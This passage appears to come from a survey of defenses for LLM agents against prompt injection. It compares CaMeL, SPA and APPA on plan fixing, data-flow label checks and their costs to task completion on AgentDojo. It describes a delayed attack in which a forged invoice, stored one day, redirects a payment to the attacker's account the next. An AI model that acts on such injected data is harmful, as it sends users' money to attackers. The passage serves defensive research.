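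CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the plan in advance, so the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This protects the order of the actions but not necessarily the data in them. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a forged invoice. The user wants to pay it, so the plan is correct, but the account number belongs to the attacker. If the agent stores the invoice on Monday, the attack may take effect only when the user asks for payment on Tuesday.

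SPA writes a complete plan and checks all its data flows before any tool runs. The check also covers actions that depend on a condition, which explicit secrecy does not cover. Stored results keep their labels, and later plans get only a description of the results. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version of the benchmark with several requests in a row, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, and completed tasks fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

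Agents fail so many tasks under labels partly because a label can only become stricter as the agent reads more data. *APPA* (2026) computes how each tool call would restrict the agent's label before the call runs, and requires explicit acceptance of any call that would restrict it. More precise labels would also help, but a language model mixes information from all the text it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore lists deciding which parts of that text should have separate labels as an open problem. It also suggests labels that measure how much an output reveals about each source.
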